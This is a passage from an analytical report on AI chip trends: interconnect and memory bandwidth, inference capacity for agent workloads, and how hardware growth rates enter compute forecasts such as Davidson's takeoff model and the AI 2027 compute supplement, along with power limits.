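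The bandwidth of PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its accelerators, rose from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 GB per second in 2023. It doubled every six years, more slowly than memory bandwidth. Nvidia's NVLink reached 900 GB per second on the H100, seven times as fast as PCIe but only about a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth. For connections outside the server, each H100 typically has one network link of 400 gigabits per second. Counting both directions, as the NVLink figure does, that is 100 GB per second, or a ninth of NVLink's speed. The number of chips in one NVLink group, which is eight in a standard H100 server, therefore matters as well as the speed of each link.

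Hobbhahn and colleagues had too little data to fit a trend for links between chips. Their 45 figures probably contain much less information than 45 independent figures would, because an industry consortium raises PCIe speeds in steps and many chips share the same value. The dataset also records only the fastest link on each chip, so a fitted line would partly measure the switch from PCIe to NVLink and to ICI, Google's link for its TPUs.

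### Memory and links since 2023

Nvidia's later chips don't follow the 2023 memory trend. The table divides the specifications of whole racks by 72 to get figures per chip.

| Per chip | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | GB300 (2025) | H100 to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,980 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.5x |
| Memory capacity, GB | 80 | 186 | 288 | 3.6x |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 3.3 | 8 | 8 | 2.4x |
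| NVLink, GB per second | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2x |
| 8-bit operations per byte of bandwidth | 600 | 625 | 625 | about the same |

Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4 in three years, almost as much as 8-bit speed. Doubling every four years would have raised it by a factor of only 1.7. Memory capacity grew faster than 8-bit speed. So the gap between memory and 8-bit arithmetic has stopped widening, at least between these chips, but it hasn't closed. Serving one user on a GB300, the 70-billion-parameter model would generate up to 114 tokens per second while using only about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic throughput.

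AMD's chips have reached the same bandwidth. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, give 8 TB per second for the MI355X, up from 6 for the MI325X.

The gap between computing speed and bandwidth is still growing in 4-bit arithmetic, where the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 but has no more bandwidth. The Rubin generation may also widen the gap in 8-bit arithmetic, because its FP8 speed rises nearly fourfold, while a typical rise in bandwidth is two- to threefold. With that same rise in bandwidth, the gap would narrow in 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's speed increases much less.

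High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up between 52% and 63% of the component cost of AI chips, and makers of gaming cards use a cheaper type of memory instead. Adding HBM raises a chip's price without raising its FLOP/s, so memory improvements can make a chip look worse in FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1 times a year, compared with 3.4 times for their total computing capacity. Most of this growth comes from making more chips, since bandwidth per chip grew only about 1.3 times a year between the H100 and the GB300. Doubling the number of identical chips doubles both totals but doesn't change the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth in each chip. The difference between the two growth rates implies that, across all chips, arithmetic per byte of bandwidth is falling by about 17% a year, the opposite of what the 2023 trends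 would predict.

### Measuring capacity for AI agents

Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, place especially heavy demands on memory. In the recorded sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so a system that has kept the cache can avoid processing most of it again. According to SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, these long conversations fill HBM and force systems to move caches to slower memory.

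In a test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300 chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that with HBM alone, 60% of the prompt processing was repeated work on text the system had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells such storage and had an interest in a workload that overfilled the HBM, but the chips' FLOP/s was the same in both cases.

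Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to capture these limits in one number. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. The index keeps the workload fixed, estimates how much of it each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. A GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent workloads, according to Nexithon Technologies, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

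Much of that difference could come from the memory left for caches. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB. Eight H100s have 140 GB left after loading it, or 17.5 GB per chip. A GB300 rack loads the weights once for 72 chips and has about 280 GB per chip left, 16 times as much.

The size of the linked group also affects the score. A GB300 in a group of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of processor. In the trillion-weight example, extra cache space would explain a factor of only about 1.25. The rest presumably comes from faster data exchange and from each chip reading fewer weights per token.

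A measured comparison gives an even larger gap between generations. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve within set limits on delay and output speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. Some of this gap is due to the limits, because a chip that can barely meet them scores close to zero. Looser limits would probably shrink the ratio, but the result still makes the index's factor of 25 easier to believe.

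Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used the index and chip sales data to find that total capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing capacity. The likely reason is a change in which chips people bought. A GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but 25 times the agent capacity, so total agent capacity rises faster as the newer racks spread. Growth of 4.6 times a year is therefore doubtful as a long-run rate, because moving from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 is a one-time gain unless later systems make a similar jump.

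In May 2026, Epoch AI had projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4 times a year, the same rate as total computing capacity, even for long prompts. That model covered only GB200 and GB300 racks and did not treat links between chips separately, so it could not capture the gain from replacing older servers. The November figure probably describes the past year better for agent workloads, but it has little bearing on training, where chips reuse each weight many times.

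## Using the trends in forecasts of AI compute

Forecasts of training compute depend mainly on how fast chips are, what they cost and how many a developer can run. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that specialised chips and new number formats were too recent for precise prediction, and advised readers to keep reassessing the rates. Forecasters have still used such rates, usually in one of two calculations.

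### From a growth rate to an amount of compute

One calculation starts with a budget:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

The other starts with the chips:

compute used in a training run = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s. At the 2022 price of $34,000 given by Epoch AI, that buys about 29,400 chips, with nothing left for servers, links or a building. If they run for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the total is

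29,400 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

At 25% utilisation, the mean that Pedersen and colleagues found in ordinary jobs, the total falls to 5.7 × 10^25.

If the developer waits five years and spends the same amount, the result depends on the growth rate of price-performance:

| Estimate | Doubling time in years | Gain over five years | Same 90-day run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
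| 2023, central | 2.1 | 5.2x | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 2023, fast end of the interval | 1.6 | 8.7x | 7.9 × 10^26 |
| 2023, slow end of the interval | 2.9 | 3.3x | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.7 | 7.7x | 7.0 × 10^26 |

The 2026 row uses a rounded doubling time. Compounding the published growth rate of 49% a year gives 7.3x instead, but the newer estimate lies inside the 2023 interval with either figure. The table also applies a trend measured in FP32 to 16-bit computing. This is a guess, though Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar rate in FP16.

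The two calculations describe the same chips, so a forecaster should use only one. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in both price-performance and chip speed counts the improvement in chips twice.

Spending is usually the less certain input. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Over five years, these rates compound to factors of 243 and 1,024, which differ by a factor of 4.2. Over the same period, the two ends of the price-performance interval differ by a factor of only 2.6.

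Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of AI tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. In a shortage like that, sellers can raise prices, so a dollar may buy less computing than the trend implies even if chips improve on schedule.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5x a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 43% a year (5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43). This is close to the 39% a year in the 2023 report, although the cost estimates probably rely on some of the same hardware prices.

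The second calculation breaks the growth down further. Because the causes multiply, their shares add up only on a log scale. FP32 speed grew 1.35x a year, and log 1.35 ÷ log 5 = 0.19, so faster chips account for about a fifth of the growth. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.6x a year for speed per chip.

| Source of growth | Per year, FP32 speed | Share | Per year, newer speed figure | Share |
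|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.35x | 19% | 1.6x | 29% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4x | 21% | 1.4x | 21% |
| More chips and everything else | 2.6x | 60% | 2.2x | 50% |

The figure for training time comes from Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. But at 1.4x a year, longer runs account for closer to a fifth of fivefold annual growth. The last row is the remainder, so it also includes any change in utilisation.

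Lengthening training runs cannot remain a source of compute growth for long. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, presumably because a developer who starts later gets better chips and software. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

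Better chips play a larger role in the growth of whole systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5x a year. It attributes this to annual increases of 1.6x in the number of chips and 1.6x in performance per chip, so each accounts for half the growth on a log scale. The machines' performance grew more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and developers may also have used a larger share of each machine or combined several machines.

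Chip sales limit how long the largest training runs can keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even if runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, the largest run's share of new chips would have to grow about 1.4x a year, and once runs stop lengthening, it would have to double every year. The share has some room to grow, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. But Epoch AI also concludes in the same analysis that scaling can continue only if the whole buildout speeds up, with capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year.

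### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's model multiplies together the quality of AI software, FLOP per dollar, and spending on the largest training run.

The funder Open Philanthropy published the work on 27 June 2023, more than four months before Epoch AI's hardware report, so the work cannot have used that report. A footnote in the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, credits the GPU figures to Epoch AI's 2022 price-performance analysis. Hobbhahn appears in the acknowledgements, and Epoch AI staff programmed the model.

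Davidson took a growth rate of 28% a year for 2006 to 2022 from this source. The rate is continuous, so one year's growth is a factor of e^0.28 = 1.32, or 32%, and the doubling time is 2.5 years. If the 28% were ordinary annual growth, the doubling time would be 2.8 years.

Davidson forecast FLOP per dollar from research spending instead of simply extending this rate. Cumulative spending on semiconductor research had grown 5.4% a year over the same period, and 28 ÷ 5.4 = 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative spending went with 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Davidson forecast that annual spending would grow 17% a year instead of about 4% once governments and companies "wake up" to AI's value. Cumulative spending responds slowly to this change, and its growth passes 10% a year only after about eight years. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles about every three years at first, more slowly than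 in the historical data. It would double about every nine months if cumulative spending also grew 17% a year.

Most of the later acceleration comes from AI taking over a growing share of chip research. In the median simulation results, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 2.7 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.3 years in the last year.

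The multiplier of 5.2 is a weak point. The same method gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Also, nobody has observed what happens when research spending grows 17% a year for a long time. Davidson called the inputs in this part of the work "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The return on hardware research is not among the seven parameters that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. The most important is the compute needed to train human-level AI, followed by the gap in compute between 20% and full automation. A rough calculation also suggests that the hardware trend has a small effect. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, which leaves out AI automation, effective compute has to grow by three orders of magnitude at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes 7.5 years. The 2.1-year doubling time in the 2023 report is equivalent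 to continuous growth of 33% a year, instead of 28%, and using it would shorten this by about five months.

Letting AI speed up research has a far larger effect. In the full report's medium scenario, takeoff lasts 5.0 years with AI automation and 14.0 years without it. The difference also reflects automation of software research and the wider economy, not just hardware research, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better chips.

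### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The rate combines 1.35x a year from better chips with 1.65x from making more of them. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production at first, and the supply of silicon wafers to become the limit after 2027.

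Dean credits the 1.35x figure to "Epoch AI's historical trend" without naming a publication. The figure matches the 2.3-year doubling time in the 2023 report, but Rahman's 2024 update found nearly the same rate, so either could be the source.

Epoch AI measured this rate for speed per chip, but Dean applies it to speed per area of silicon and also counts production by area. The difference was small in the past, when chip area grew only slightly. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon, so speed per area would grow 2.5x in three years, or 1.35x a year. Combining Dean's production figures with growth in speed per chip would count the extra silicon twice.

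AI research has little effect on hardware in this forecast. Dean expected AI-designed chips to raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 to 2.4 times that of the H100, compared with 2.2 times on the baseline trend. The forecast differs from Davidson's on this point partly because it ends in 2027, and designing and manufacturing a chip takes up much of the time before then.

The rate of hardware improvement affects this forecast less than growth in chip production does. Simple compounding from 10 million H100-equivalents gives about 90 million by December 2027. Replacing the 1.35x hardware rate with the ends of the 2023 report's interval, 1.31x and 1.39x, gives 83 million and 98 million. If chips did not improve, the total would still reach 40 million.

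So far the forecast has held up fairly well. Dean's figures imply that the compute produced each year would grow 2.2x to 2.3x in 2025 and 2026, slightly less than the measured 2.5x. But the forecast for Rubin looks too high. Dean expected it to have 2.4 times the B200's 16-bit speed, while Tang and colleagues list a preliminary figure of 1.8 times.

### Common errors

A forecaster can easily count a format gain twice when the source of a growth rate doesn't state the number format. Over five years, 1.6x a year compounds to 10.5x. A forecaster who then doubles the result because developers will move from 16 to 8 bits gets 21x, although the 1.6x rate probably already includes gains from similar moves in the past. If shorter formats will add little more performance, even 10.5x is too high, and the FP32 rate of 1.35x a year, which compounds to 4.5x, may be a better guide.

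Sales figures overstate the compute in use. A chip needs a building and a power supply before it can run, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Old chips also stop being used to train frontier models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A forecast that adds up all chips ever sold will overstate the compute available for the largest training runs, even if every chip still works.

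Peak speed is the wrong measure for work limited by memory, such as running AI agents. Dean avoided this mistake by counting arithmetic for training and memory bandwidth for running models. The specialised chip Dean imagined for 2027 equals 100 H100s in arithmetic but 200 in bandwidth.

Extrapolating from short trends causes the largest errors. In 2023, quarterly additions of compute were growing about 6x a year. Extending that rate for two years would have predicted 36x growth, while the later rate of 2.5x a year gives about 6x. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI found that the change was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips began. Extrapolating from spending trends is just as unreliable. Anthropic's compute spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and if it grew fourfold a year for five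 more years, it would reach about $41 trillion, roughly a third of the world's economic output.

Growth rates for new chips and for all chips can also differ. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. This is compatible with quarterly sales growing 2.5x a year, because the total still reflects the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

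### Power as a second limit

A developer with enough money for chips may still lack the electricity to run them. For a site with a fixed power supply, the calculation is

peak computing speed = power × energy efficiency

Hobbhahn and colleagues measured energy efficiency as peak FLOP/s divided by thermal design power, the heat that a chip's cooling system must remove. Actual peak power is often 1.5 times higher than thermal design power, and average power is lower, so the measure suits trends better than exact comparisons. In FP32, efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, or grew 26% a year. From this they concluded that energy was "not (yet)" a realistic bottleneck, though it could become one.

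That conclusion was reasonable for a single chip but was of little use for estimating total demand. Chip speed grew 35% a year and efficiency 26%, so power per chip would rise only about 7% a year. The number of chips grew much faster, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year.

Later estimates of energy-efficiency growth differ. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gave a doubling time of 2 years, which fits the 40% in the title. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Over five years, compute at a site with fixed power would grow 5.4x at 40% a year and 3.6x at 29%.

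The 2.7 looks like the mistake, given Rahman's figure, but there are reasons to plan with a figure closer to it. In the overview's example, the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. For whole supercomputers, performance grew 2.5x a year and power 2.0x, which implies an improvement of only 25% a year. Dean expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1.0 kilowatts in 2024 to 0.55 in 2027, an improvement of 22% a year. At 40% a year, it would fall to 0.36.

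Epoch AI also reports that the watts needed per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and price-performance improved at about the same rate. A forecast that chip spending will triple therefore implies that the new chips will need about three times as much power. Dean projected that AI data centres would need 62 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, up from 9 in 2024.

In an older forecast, Epoch AI accounted for both limits using the expansion plans of chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers, and found that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a nine-month run of that size would need about 21 million H100-equivalents. At Dean's figure of 0.55 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 12 gigawatts, or half that if the developer could train entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation.

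The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the largest site kept growing at the past supercomputer trend of 2.5x a year, it would reach 21 million in about three years, near the end of 2029. A developer could also spread the run over several sites, which would reduce the demand on any one grid but require fast links between the sites.
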